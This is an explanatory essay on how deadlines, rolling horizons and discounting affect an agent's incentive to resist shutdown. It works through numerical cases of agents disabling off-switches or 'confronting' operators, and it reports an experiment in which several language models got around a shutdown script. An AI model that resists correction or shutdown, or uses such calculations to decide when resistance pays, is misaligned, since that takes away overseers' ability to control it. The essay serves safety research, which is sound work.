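# Fixed deadlines, rolling horizons and an agent's incentive to resist interruption

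## Objectives, horizons and interruption

A fixed deadline and a rolling horizon both limit how much of the future an artificial agent's objective takes into account. An objective with a fixed deadline gives no weight to anything after a set time. An objective with a rolling horizon gives weight to a period of constant length that starts at the present, so its end moves forward as time passes. The difference matters in AI safety because people need to be able to pause, correct or shut down the systems they build, and an agent that pursues an objective may have a reason to stop them. The strength of that reason depends partly on how much of the future still counts toward the objective.

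### Agents, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for making decisions in sequence. An agent is a system that interacts with an environment step by step. It receives an observation, chooses an action, and then receives a new observation and a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the agent's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. A policy's value in a given situation is the expected sum of rewards starting from that situation.

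At each step, a machine that stamps lids can either run, which earns 1 unit of reward, or stand idle, which earns nothing. The value of a policy is the total reward the machine can expect from now on if it follows that policy. Over ten steps, "always run" has a value of 10 and "run every other step" has a value of 5. If there is an even chance that a power cut will wipe out the last five steps, the value of "always run" drops to 7.5. The risk of an interruption lowers the value of a policy without affecting the reward the machine has already earned.

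Writers on this subject often say that an agent "wants" or "prefers" something, which need not imply that it has inner experience. For readers who object to such language, Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, suggests taking it to mean that the agent acts as if it wanted the thing, just as a chess program acts as if it wanted checkmate.

### Discount weights

Simply adding up rewards runs into trouble when the future has no end, because the total may be infinite. The usual remedy is to multiply each reward by a weight before adding. In the model that the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1937, the weight depends only on how far off the reward is. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, let it depend on the agent's age as well. Write d(k, t) for the weight that an agent at time k puts on reward arriving at time t, and r(t) for the reward it expects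 at time t. The value at time k is then

V(k) = d(k, k) × r(k) + d(k, k+1) × r(k+1) + d(k, k+2) × r(k+2) + …

Rewards from before time k do not appear in the sum.

Lattimore and Hutter describe several standard choices of weights, including one for a deadline and one for a rolling horizon. Under a *fixed lifetime*, which corresponds to a deadline, the weight d(k, t) is 1 if t < m and 0 otherwise. Under a *constant horizon*, which corresponds to a rolling horizon, it is 1 if t − k < H and 0 otherwise. The only formal difference is that the second rule depends on k, the agent's present time.

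The tables below give the weights for the lid machine with m = 4 and H = 4, counting steps from 0. A dash marks a step that has already passed, and the last column gives the value of running at every step.

Fixed lifetime, m = 4:

| Present time | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 | t = 5 | t = 6 | Value of running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
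| k = 1 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| k = 2 | – | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Constant horizon, H = 4:

| Present time | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 | t = 5 | t = 6 | Value of running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| k = 1 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| k = 2 | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

At step 0 the two machines have identical weights. Two steps later, the first has half its value left and the second has all of it. In this simple case, each machine would lose whatever value it has left if it were permanently shut down.

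A fixed lifetime requires the designer to know m in advance. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) points out that this is often impossible, because how long people let a system run tends to depend on how well it performs. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) adopts a fixed lifetime anyway and supposes that the agent is "then retired". It counts step m itself, which shifts the window by one. A constant horizon doesn't require a known end date and is common in game-playing programs because it keeps the search small, but the agent may change its mind.

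The third choice, and the most common one, is *geometric discounting*, in which d(k, t) is γ raised to the power t, for some γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, each further step of delay reduces the weight by 5%, and the weight never quite reaches zero. Lattimore and Hutter mention one justification, which is that the agent has a probability of 1 − γ of dying at each step and gives no weight to what happens afterwards. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number never changes which policy is best, so one can restate the weights at each step as 1, 0.95, 0.9025 and so on, counted from the present. On that scale the lid machine's value is 1/(1 − γ), or 20 units, however old it is. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 1/(1 − γ) as the "effective horizon" of geometric discounting. Hutter instead defines the effective horizon as the number of steps after which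 no more than half of the total weight remains, which is 14 for γ = 0.95. On either measure the horizon moves forward with the agent, as a constant horizon does, but rewards beyond it still carry some weight.

### Time consistency

Weights are time-consistent if an agent that has learned nothing new still prefers the plan it made earlier. The condition about new information matters because a policy already specifies what to do in each situation that might arise, so an agent that responds to a surprise may be carrying out its plan. An inconsistent agent departs from its plan even when everything goes as expected. Suppose that the lid machine can take one special job, worth either 1 unit at step 3 or 2 units at step 4, and need not commit until step 3. With the constant horizon in the table, the machine at step 0 puts a weight of 1 on step 3 and 0 on step 4, so it plans to take the smaller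 job. At step 1, both jobs fall inside the window, and it switches to the larger one. With the fixed lifetime, it plans to take the smaller job and sticks to that plan, which is consistent but yields one unit less.

Lattimore and Hutter call discount weights time-consistent if the same policies are optimal at every time in every possible environment. Inconsistent weights may therefore do no harm in a particular environment. For example, a machine that can only idle or earn 1 unit per step by running has no reason to revise its plan, whatever its horizon. Fixed lifetimes and geometric discounting are consistent, but constant horizons generally are not. Lattimore and Hutter also prove exactly which weights are consistent.

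### Four things called a horizon

Suppose the lid machine's weights drop to zero at step 1,000, its planning software looks 10 steps ahead, its owner intends to scrap it at step 600, and it was trained in runs of 200 steps each. An engineer could reasonably call any of these numbers the machine's horizon, and arguments about deadlines and shutdown go wrong when they switch between these meanings.

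The 1,000 belongs to the objective. It settles which rewards count, and so what the machine has to gain by carrying on.

The 10 is the planner's horizon, which the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines as how far the agent looks into the future when deciding what to do. The textbook calls an agent that looks only one step ahead greedy or myopic. A chess program may search only a few moves ahead even though a win counts whenever it comes. In practice, a short search can behave much like a short objective, because rewards beyond the search depth don't affect the choice unless the program adds an estimate of them. Cutting off a time-consistent objective at a fixed search depth may therefore make it time-inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a deep enough search makes the resulting loss as small as one likes, provided that the original weights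 have a finite sum. A rolling horizon can therefore be part of either the objective or the planning rule, whereas a fixed deadline, in the sense used here, is part of the objective.

The owner's figure of 600 steps is a fact about the world, and the machine's objective need not match it. In this example the objective counts 400 steps that the owner intends to take away, so the planned scrapping gives the machine something to lose. If the numbers were reversed, the machine would run for 400 steps in which nothing it did affected its value, and it would lose nothing by being scrapped as planned.

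The 200 steps are the length of a training episode, a bounded run over which a learning agent's reward is added up. Episodes often end because the trainers set a time limit, and the agent may be unable to tell when that limit will arrive. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes "time-unaware" agents, whose input does not include the time remaining. They often still perform fairly well, perhaps because the limits are so long that they rarely reach them, or because something else in their observations happens to correlate with the time. Training in runs of 200 steps may affect how a system behaves, but it does not give the system an objective that ends at step 200.

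### Interruption

An interruption is any outside act that pauses, corrects or shuts down an agent. It may be temporary or permanent. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, model temporary interruption as a forced change of policy. An operator presses a button, and for a while the agent follows a different rule, such as "step back from the cliff" or "stop moving". Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, argues that correction and shutdown are closely related, even though a corrected agent keeps running. Shutting an agent down is like giving it the goal of stopping at once, and giving it a new goal is like shutting it down and replacing it with another agent. Either event removes the one agent that was working towards the old goal.

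The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. Perez argues that a button is the easy part. Someone must also have the authority to press it and evidence that pressing it is justified, and a capable system may act to get around the stop.

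*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard argument that an agent maximizing almost any objective can achieve more if it continues to operate, and so has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown. The agent doesn't need a drive to survive, because staying in operation is useful for stamping lids in the same way that electricity is. Hudson models the argument as a small game in which an agent gets a payoff of U if it finishes its task and 0 if a human stops it. The agent can disconnect the off-switch, but doing so reduces its payoff by c, which is less than U. If it cannot ignore a stop request and expects the human to make one, it gets U − c by disconnecting the switch and 0 by leaving it alone.

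A learning system may come to avoid interruption without reasoning about its incentives. Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, the more important job. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a human shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. The robot then has more reason to stay inside than its designers intended, because the interventions have become part of the task it is learning.

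Whether an agent has an incentive to resist shutdown depends on which outcome its objective ranks higher. Thornley proves, under fairly mild conditions, that an agent that prefers its shutdown button to remain unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and that one that prefers the button pressed will try to get it pressed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that survival being useful for one goal does not show that it is useful for the whole set. This is a fair objection to the claim that capable agents will generally resist shutdown. It does less to weaken the narrower claim that when an objective does favour continuing, the amount at stake depends on how much of the future the objective counts. Another of Thornley's results fits this narrower claim, since it shows that more patient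 agents will give up more now to keep control of the button later.

### Corrigibility

Designers would instead like an agent to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction, including shutdown, without resisting it or manipulating the people who carry it out. The original definition by Soares and colleagues has four parts. The agent must at least tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help. It must not deceive or manipulate them. It should tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least report the fault. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other agents. The definition does not require the agent to obey just anyone. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) explicitly distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a merely submissive one, which follows any instruction,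 including malicious ones.

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no incentive to resist shutdown, and they distrusted designs that leave the incentive in place and block the ways of acting on it. They also showed that the obvious fix, rewarding the agent for shutting down when someone presses the shutdown button, is hard to get right. If the reward is too small, the agent gains by preventing the press. If it is too large, the agent gains by provoking one, possibly by behaving badly enough to alarm its operators.

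They left the problem open in 2015, and there has been formal progress since. Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, splits the objective into five parts, giving the most weight to deference to humans and the least to the ordinary task, and proves that the resulting agent meets the conditions in a version of the off-switch game. Hudson's construction reduces the agent's horizon to a single step, but rewards it in that step for the long-run value its action would have had if nobody could change its goal, plus a small bonus for accepting changes. Both methods change what the agent is rewarded for. A deadline is much simpler because it leaves the rewards as they are and changes only which of them count.

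## What an agent loses when it is interrupted

A deadline could make an agent easier to stop by reducing what it would lose if interrupted. This loss, the agent's stake, is the value it expects if it continues minus the value it expects if it is interrupted, both measured by its objective at that moment. For an agent that receives reward at a steady rate and faces permanent shutdown, the stake shrinks as a deadline approaches but stays constant under a rolling horizon. The stake follows a different pattern if the reward comes all at once or the interruption is only a pause.

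### Steady reward and permanent shutdown

Suppose the lid machine earns r units at every step and would earn nothing after a permanent shutdown. Its stake is what it would lose if it were shut down at step k. If its objective ends at step m, only m − k more steps count, so its stake is r(m − k). If it has a rolling horizon, it always has H steps ahead of it, so its stake is rH. Under geometric discounting, r units per step are always worth r/(1 − γ), so that is its stake. Only the stake with a fixed deadline depends on the current step k.

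A positive stake gives the machine something to gain by resisting, but resistance may fail, and it may cost something. Let p be the probability that resisting averts a shutdown that would otherwise happen, and let c be the cost of trying, in units of reward. Compared with complying, resisting adds p times the stake and subtracts c. The machine therefore does better by resisting when

p × stake > c.

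Thornley describes a similar choice. The agent can leave its shutdown button alone and expect someone to press it with probability g, or it can try to prevent the press, which lowers the probability to f. The difference g − f corresponds to p. In Thornley's basic case the agent gives up nothing by trying, so any positive stake is enough to make it try. The size of the stake matters once the agent has to give something up to resist.

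An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters: r = 1, m = 100, H = 20, γ = 0.95 and p = 0.1.

| Objective | Stake at step k | Resists at c = 1.5 | Resists at c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline, m = 100 | 100 − k | Before step 85 | Before step 70 |
| Rolling horizon, H = 20 | 20 | Always | Never |
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 20 | Always | Never |

With the lower penalty for resisting, the deadline looks like the safer design because the machine stops resisting for its last 15 steps, while the other two never stop. With the higher penalty, it looks worse because only the deadline machine ever resists. That machine has more to lose from interruption than the other two until step 80, when all three have the same amount to lose. To deter it at step 0, an operator would have to set the penalty to at least 10 units, compared with 2 for the others. Whether a deadline makes an agent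 easier to correct therefore depends on when the correction comes and how the remaining time compares with the horizon the agent would otherwise have had.

An agent that is better at resisting also complies for less time under the same deadline. If the deadline machine's attempts always worked (p = 1), it would resist at a cost of 1.5 through step 98.

### Removing a standing risk

The rule above applies when an agent is deciding whether to resist one particular shutdown. An agent may also be able to remove the risk of shutdown before anyone tries to shut it down. Suppose each step of work earns 1 unit and carries a 10% risk of permanent shutdown at the end of the step. The agent can instead spend one step guarding against shutdown, say by welding a cover over its off-switch. That step earns nothing, but it removes the risk immediately and permanently.

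Backward induction solves this kind of problem by starting from the last step. With one step left, working earns 1 and guarding earns 0, so the machine works. With two steps left, guarding is worth 1, because the machine earns nothing now but is certain to earn 1 on the next step. Working is worth 1.9, because the machine earns 1 now and has a 90% chance of earning another 1. In general, with n steps left, guarding is worth n − 1 and working is worth 1 + 0.9 × V(n − 1), where V(n − 1) is the value of the better choice with n − 1 steps left.

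| Steps left | Guard now | Work now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | Work |
| 2 | 1 | 1.90 | Work |
| 3 | 2 | 2.71 | Work |
| 4 | 3 | 3.44 | Work |
| 5 | 4 | 4.10 | Work |
| 6 | 5 | 4.69 | Guard |
| 7 | 6 | 5.50 | Guard |
| 8 | 7 | 6.40 | Guard |

A machine benefits overall from guarding against interruption only when at least six steps remain before its deadline. If the deadline is step 100 and the machine can guard from the start, it will do so at step 0, when it has the most to lose. It has less to lose as the deadline approaches, but by then its off-switch no longer works. If it first gets the chance to guard at step 95 or later, it leaves the switch alone.

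A rolling planner uses the same table, but always the same row, because it always looks H steps ahead. With H = 6, it guards immediately by disabling its switch. With H = 5, it never guards, however long it might have run, because guarding is a slight loss over five steps. It works for ten steps on average before someone shuts it down, but at each step it considers only the next five.

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) works out the same trade-off under geometric discounting. The agent in this model can "confront" its operators by taking control, which always succeeds and permanently ends the risk of shutdown. Confronting uses up one step and carries a further penalty C. When C = 0, the agent gains by confronting if the discount factor γ exceeds (1 − √q)/(1 − q), where q is the risk of shutdown at each step. For q = 0.1,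 the threshold is about 0.76, which corresponds to an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), of roughly four steps.

Saklakov also calculates the most reward an agent would give up in order to confront. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, the agent would give up as much as 48.75 steps' worth of reward. With γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk, it would give up only 3.74. An agent with γ = 0.5 would not confront even if it had to give up nothing and faced a 50% chance of shutdown at every step. Putting γ = 0.95 and a 10% risk into the formula gives 12.1, and the equivalent sum for a rolling horizon of 20 steps gives 10.2, so the two kinds of horizon give similar results here. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that confrontation always succeeds. An agent that might fail and lose everything would need more at stake before it tried.

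### Payment on completion

The stake falls towards a deadline in these examples because the reward is spread evenly over time. Suppose instead that the machine gets nothing for individual lids and 50 units for completing an order before step 100, which it is sure to do if nobody stops it. Until it finishes, a permanent shutdown would make it lose all 50 units, whether 90 steps remain or two. With p = 0.1, resisting is worth 5 units at any point before completion. If resisting reduces its reward by 3 units, the machine rewarded per lid stops resisting at step 70, while the machine rewarded per order keeps resisting until it finishes, when its stake drops to zero.

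If success is uncertain, the stake may grow as the agent gets closer to finishing. For a payment of 50 units, a machine that starts with an even chance of finishing has a stake of 25, which rises to 49 once it is 98% sure of finishing. Geometric discounting makes the stake grow even when success is certain, because a payment is discounted less as it gets closer. With γ = 0.95, the same payment is worth 10.7 when it is thirty steps away, 29.9 when it is ten steps away and 50 when it is due.

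A rolling planner gives the payment no weight until it enters the window. With H = 20, a payment due at step 50 contributes nothing to the stake up to step 30 and all 50 units at step 31. Before that, the machine has no reason to protect the payment, but also no reason to work for it. It would never start an order that took 30 steps to complete unless it received some reward along the way. For the same reason, it would not prepare in time for threats that need early preparation.

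*Revisiting the shutdown problem* by Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three 2025 models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown and continued with the problems between 88% and 95% of the time. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, since the models had been told to complete a task and had no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt it. Telling the models to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up with three leading models, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance by explaining how the models should shut themselves down. The models may have had a large stake in finishing, but confusion about conflicting instructions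 would also explain much of the results.

### Temporary pauses

During a pause of L steps, the machine with a steady reward loses r units for each paused step that its objective still counts, which is r × min(L, m − k) in total under a deadline and r × min(L, H) under a rolling horizon. Both machines lose 5 units in a five-step pause, until the deadline machine has fewer than five steps left. With p = 0.1, resisting that pause is worth only half a unit, so neither machine resists if doing so means giving up 1.5 units. Long pauses affect the two machines differently. A 20-step pause removes all the reward that the H = 20 machine counts, so it has as much reason to resist the pause as to resist permanent shutdown, even though it would resume work afterwards.

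When the machine with an order to complete is paused, its loss depends on its slack, which is the number of steps until the deadline minus the number of steps of work remaining. It loses the full payment if the pause is longer than the slack, and nothing otherwise. If the machine does not know how long the pause will be, its expected loss is between these two amounts. The next table assumes that the pause is equally likely to last any whole number of steps from 1 to 10.

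| Slack, in steps | Chance that the pause makes the order late | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0 |
| 7 | 30% | 15 |
| 5 | 50% | 25 |
| 3 | 70% | 35 |
| 0 | 100% | 50 |

With p = 0.1, the machine resists when it has fewer than seven steps of slack if the penalty for resisting is 1.5, and fewer than four if the penalty is 3. Here an approaching deadline makes the agent harder to interrupt, whereas with steady reward it made interruption easier.

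Slack stays the same while the machine works steadily, because each step reduces both the time left and the work left by one. It shrinks when something holds the machine up, such as a jam, a late delivery of steel or a pause. An agent that has accepted several pauses may therefore resist the next one, even though its objective has not changed.

A rolling planner can treat a short delay as a total loss. Suppose a reward of 50 units is 15 steps away and a five-step pause would move it to 20 steps away. With H = 20, the delayed reward falls just outside the window, so the planner's calculated value drops by all 50 units. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.95, the same delay lowers the reward's present value by about 5.2 units.

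An agent may also treat pauses and permanent shutdown differently when its objective concerns people. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) analyses a robot whose objective is to maintain a person's long-term power, meaning the person's ability to achieve various goals. The robot controls whether its own pause button and destroy button work. In most cases it enables only the pause button. It enables the destroy button as well only if the person is very unlikely to use it, and it disables both only if the person could achieve very little without the robot. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) reaches a similar result with a newer version of the model. These results fit the arithmetic above, because a paused robot can go back to helping. A far-sighted robot (γ is 0.99 in the numerical examples) therefore loses little by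 allowing pauses and a great deal by allowing its own destruction.

### When the interruption carries information

The formulas so far treat an interruption as a loss that gives the agent no information. But people usually stop a machine for a reason, and an agent that is unsure of its goal can benefit from their judgment. Suppose the lid machine does not know whether its lids fit. Carrying on is worth 20 units if they fit and −10 if they don't, and the two cases are equally likely. If the machine disables its switch and carries on, it earns 5 units on average. If it leaves the switch to a person who can tell whether the lids fit, it earns 10 on average, because the person lets it earn 20 when they fit and stops it at 0 when they don't.

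*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) proves a general version of this result. A robot that is uncertain about the value of its action never gains by disabling the switch, provided that the human decides rationally whether to press it. An off-switch differs from a random failure, such as a lightning strike, because the press is correlated with the value of the action. The robot benefits less from leaving the switch enabled as it becomes more confident that its action is good (or bad), and it may gain by disabling the switch if it expects the human to make mistakes.

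Thorstad raises a related objection to Thornley's theorem. A dog that has found something disgusting would rather eat it than not, but drops it when its owner says so. An agent that would prefer to keep running may likewise change its mind when asked to stop, either because the request is evidence that continuing would be harmful or because the agent cares about respecting requests. Both possibilities change the values used to calculate the stake. Neither helps if the agent's objective counts only lids and the agent is certain of that objective.

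### Far-sightedness and the power-seeking theorems

The stake measures how strongly a given objective favours continuing. A separate line of research examines how many objectives favour continuing at all, and how that number depends on the agent's far-sightedness. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study agents that choose optimally in environments with finitely many states. They take a set of rewards, consider every way of assigning them to the states, and count how many of the resulting goals make a particular action optimal. An action "tends" to be optimal, compared with an alternative, if it is optimal for at least as many goals as the alternative is.

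A small example shows why patience matters. A machine at a junction can either enter an "off" state and stay there forever or go into a corridor that leads to three rooms, where it can stay in any one of them. Each of these five places gives a different reward for every step the machine spends there, even when it is switched off. If the machine maximizes only its next reward, it compares the off state with the corridor, and the off state is better for half of the possible goals. If it maximizes only its long-run average reward, it ignores the corridor's reward and compares the off state with the best of the three rooms. The off state is then better for only a quarter of the possible goals.

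Some of Turner and colleagues' results hold at every discount rate but require strict symmetry. The agent must be able to match, step for step after one action, whatever it can do after the other. The example lacks this symmetry because the machine can reach the off state one step sooner than it can reach any room. If it could also stay in the corridor, the match would be exact. Their main result about shutdown needs less symmetry but assumes that the agent maximizes average reward, which is the limit as γ approaches 1. They prove that optimal agents in that setting tend to avoid states they can never leave, such as being shut down. For values of γ close to 1, they only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. They also caution that real tasks are often only partly observable and that trained systems rarely behave optimally.

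*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the theory to a wider range of decision-making procedures and shows that the proportion of goals favouring power-seeking rises with the amount of power at stake. This resembles the rule for a single agent's stake, but it concerns the share of possible goals, and we can infer little from it about how strongly any one agent would resist interruption.

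Training does not pick goals at random, so *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only goals under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Several goals can meet this condition. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the rewards equally well. When testers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

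Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a situation that it never met in training, where one action shuts it down. Their proof works by swapping rewards:

- Start with a goal that favours shutdown. Exchange the reward it gives to the shutdown state with the reward it gives to another new state, one that the agent can keep returning to.
- The exchange affects only states outside the training data, so the new goal fits the training just as well as the old one.
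- The agent visits the shutdown state once and the other state repeatedly. If the expected number of visits, discounted by γ, is more than 1, the new goal favours staying on.

If n states meet this condition, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training favour avoiding shutdown, so with nine such states, at least 90% do. More states meet the condition when the agent is more patient (higher γ). For example, a state that the agent can remain in, but that takes four steps longer to reach than the shutdown state, meets it when γ exceeds about 0.72. If the state takes ten steps longer to reach, γ must exceed about 0.84.

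The percentage can be read as a probability only if the agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. Krakovna and Kramar list this among their simplifying assumptions, along with non-negative rewards, a high γ, and a new situation from which the agent can't return to any state it saw in training. Thorstad thinks the equal-likelihood assumption is implausible for current systems, because they generalize from what they have learned. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one.

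Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes three objections to Turner and colleagues. The first is that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, which matters for arguments about catastrophe but not for the question of interruption. The second is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. So either the shutdown problem has an easy solution, or the number of available states is a poor guide to what a sophisticated agent would do. The third objection is that rearranging an agent's rewards shows nothing about how that agent will behave, or even about which goals it could easily have ended up with. For example,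 someone who values helping an old lady across the street was never at serious risk of acquiring the reversed values, in which robbing her is good.

The Dreamland objection to counting is strong because it shows that the result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. The third objection is also fair, but it relies on training to produce the right attitude to shutdown, and whether training does so is an empirical question. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but argues that it may predict little about an agent without some knowledge of its goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reads the theorems more favourably, as proof of a tendency in the settings they cover, but stresses that they describe most goals under symmetry assumptions and not any particular agent. Saklakov cites the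 theorems for the claim that almost all reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, which is more than they prove. In the junction example, a quarter of reward functions do not favour it, and Saklakov's own threshold shows that a sufficiently impatient agent has no incentive to confront anyone.

Turner and colleagues, and Krakovna and Kramar, all work with discounted or average reward, so none of their theorems applies directly to a deadline. Average reward is an especially poor guide because it ignores any finite stretch of time, while an objective with a deadline counts only a finite stretch. The swapping argument still carries over in outline. With a deadline, a state counts in the argument only if the agent can visit it more than once in the time remaining, so a state that takes four steps longer to reach than shutdown counts only if at least six steps are left. As the deadline approaches,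 fewer states count, and the guaranteed share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown falls. Under a rolling horizon, the agent always has the same number of steps to make those visits.

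## A deadline written into the objective

An objective that stops counting reward at step m gives a machine no reason to keep running after that step, but no reason to switch itself off either. David Dalrymple (davidad) adds a reason to switch off with a *shutdown timer*, a reward design under which the best policy is to be off by a set time. *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (davidad, 2023) recommends building a timer into an AI system instead of a shutdown button, so that people can change course each time the timer runs out. He had worked out the mathematics in an earlier post. The design needs rewards that depend on the clock and a large penalty for still running when time is up.

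### Rewards that depend on the clock

Most models of agents assume that an action in a given situation earns the same reward whenever it happens, and that the agent discounts geometrically (economists usually say "exponentially"). Other kinds of discounting make an agent inconsistent only if it measures time from the present, although people often defend geometric discounting by arguing that any alternative makes an agent inconsistent.

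Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give the exact condition. Weights are time-consistent if and only if, for each later time k, there is a positive number α(k) such that

d(k, t) = α(k) × d(0, t) for every t from k onwards.

The agent may rescale its original weights as it ages, as long as their proportions stay the same. Suppose it must choose between one reward at step 3 and another at step 4. Its choice depends only on the ratio of the two weights. If that ratio changes as the agent ages, then for some pairs of rewards it will plan to take one and later take the other.

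A fixed deadline passes this test because the weights on the remaining steps never change. Weights that depend only on delay pass only if they are geometric, meaning that each extra step of delay reduces the weight by the same factor. Steps 3 and 4 are three and four steps away when seen from step 0, but zero and one step away when seen from step 3. The ratio between their weights must be the same from both points, and the same holds for every other pair of neighbouring steps.

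An agent with a clock can value some times over others much more freely without later having reason to change its plan. If lids stamped on Mondays count double, for example, the lid machine can plan its week around Monday and stick to the plan. But if it always counts the next day's lids double, it will put off its best work every day.

davidad goes further and lets the reward function itself change with time, so that the clock determines what earns a reward as well as how much the reward counts. Write r(t, s, a) for the reward from taking action a in situation s at time t. The agent maximizes the sum of these rewards from the present onwards. The objective remains time-consistent because the total for a whole run is the total for its first part plus the total for the rest, with the clock still reading correctly when the rest begins. Once the first part is over, its total is a fixed amount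 and has no effect on which continuation is best.

### Joining two objectives

A time-bounded objective consists of a length, in steps, and a reward function for each of those steps. Two such objectives can run one after the other. If stamping lids lasts 10 steps and sweeping the floor lasts 5, the joined objective lasts 15 steps. It uses the stamping rewards for steps 0 to 9 and the sweeping rewards for steps 10 to 14, with step 10 counting as step 0 of sweeping.

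The agent has this whole objective from the beginning. At step 8 it already counts the sweeping rewards, so it will stamp one fewer lid if the time saved lets it sweep enough extra floor. The shutdown timer relies on this foresight, because the agent has to prepare for the end of its task while still doing it.

### The shutdown timer

Take any task with a time limit of n steps and a reward between a and b at each step. After it, davidad adds a shutdown objective, which can be as short as one step. An agent that is off when this objective begins gets 0, and one that is still running gets

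−n × (b − a) × C,

where C is a number greater than 1 that the designer chooses. The quantity n × (b − a) is the most that the agent's conduct could possibly change its total reward from the task. The penalty is C times as large.

Suppose the lid machine has 10 steps and can earn between 0 and 1 at each, and its designer sets C = 100. The penalty for still running at step 10 is then 10 × 1 × 100 = 1,000 units. Let q be the probability that the machine's best policy leaves it running at step 10. Even if that policy earns the maximum from stamping, its value is at most 10 − 1,000q. Now suppose that the machine could instead follow some policy that is certain to have it off in time. Even if that policy earns nothing at all from stamping, its value is at least 0. The best policy must do at least as well, so

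10 − 1,000q ≥ 0, and therefore q ≤ 0.01.

The machine shuts down on time with probability at least 0.99. With general rewards, the same comparison gives a probability of at least 1 − 1/C.

This is a worst case, and an optimal agent will usually be more reliable, because it accepts a risk of overrunning only if it gains something by doing so. Suppose a careful shutdown takes three steps and always works, while a hasty one takes one step but has a small chance of jamming the machine in the "on" position. The machine stamps for 7 steps if it shuts down carefully and 9 if it shuts down hastily, so haste gains 2 units. With a penalty of 1,000, haste is worthwhile only if the chance of jamming is below 0.2%.

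The proof assumes that some policy shuts the machine down with certainty. Real hardware can't guarantee this, but a weaker result still holds. If the most reliable policy fails with probability ε, the same comparison gives q ≤ 1/C + ε. With C = 100 and a failure rate of 0.5%, the machine might still be running in up to 1.5% of cases.

A designer might respond by making the penalty C enormous, but this distorts the machine's priorities. If C is 1,000 units, eliminating a 0.5% risk of failure is worth 5 units, or half of everything the machine could earn by stamping. If C is 10,000, it is worth 50 units, and the machine would give up stamping entirely to be slightly more likely to be off. davidad expects that a moderate C would not justify drastic precautions, such as building another agent to guarantee the shutdown, but whether it would depends on how much stamping the machine would have to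 give up to take them.

The designer also has to define what counts as being off. Yudkowsky (2016) writes in *Shutdown problem* that a proper definition has to rule out an AI that suspends itself but leaves a hidden copy running to finish its old goal. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, describes a dilemma for any system with a goal of this kind. A system whose goal is to press an off-switch may find a way to press it and keep running, while one whose goal is simply to be off may find a destructive way to get there. Conitzer suggests combining the two, so that the goal is to press the switch and thereby shut down.

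The definition also matters in ordinary use, when operators pause the machine. Suppose an operator pauses the lid machine from step 8 to step 11 and the objective treats a paused machine as still running. The machine then loses the 1 unit it would have earned at step 8 and incurs the 1,000-unit penalty, so it has far more reason to resist this pause than to resist permanent shutdown.

### Working backwards from the end

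To find the best policy, a learner needs to estimate Q(t, s, a), the value of taking action a in situation s at time t and choosing well from then on. It satisfies the *finite-horizon Bellman equation*:

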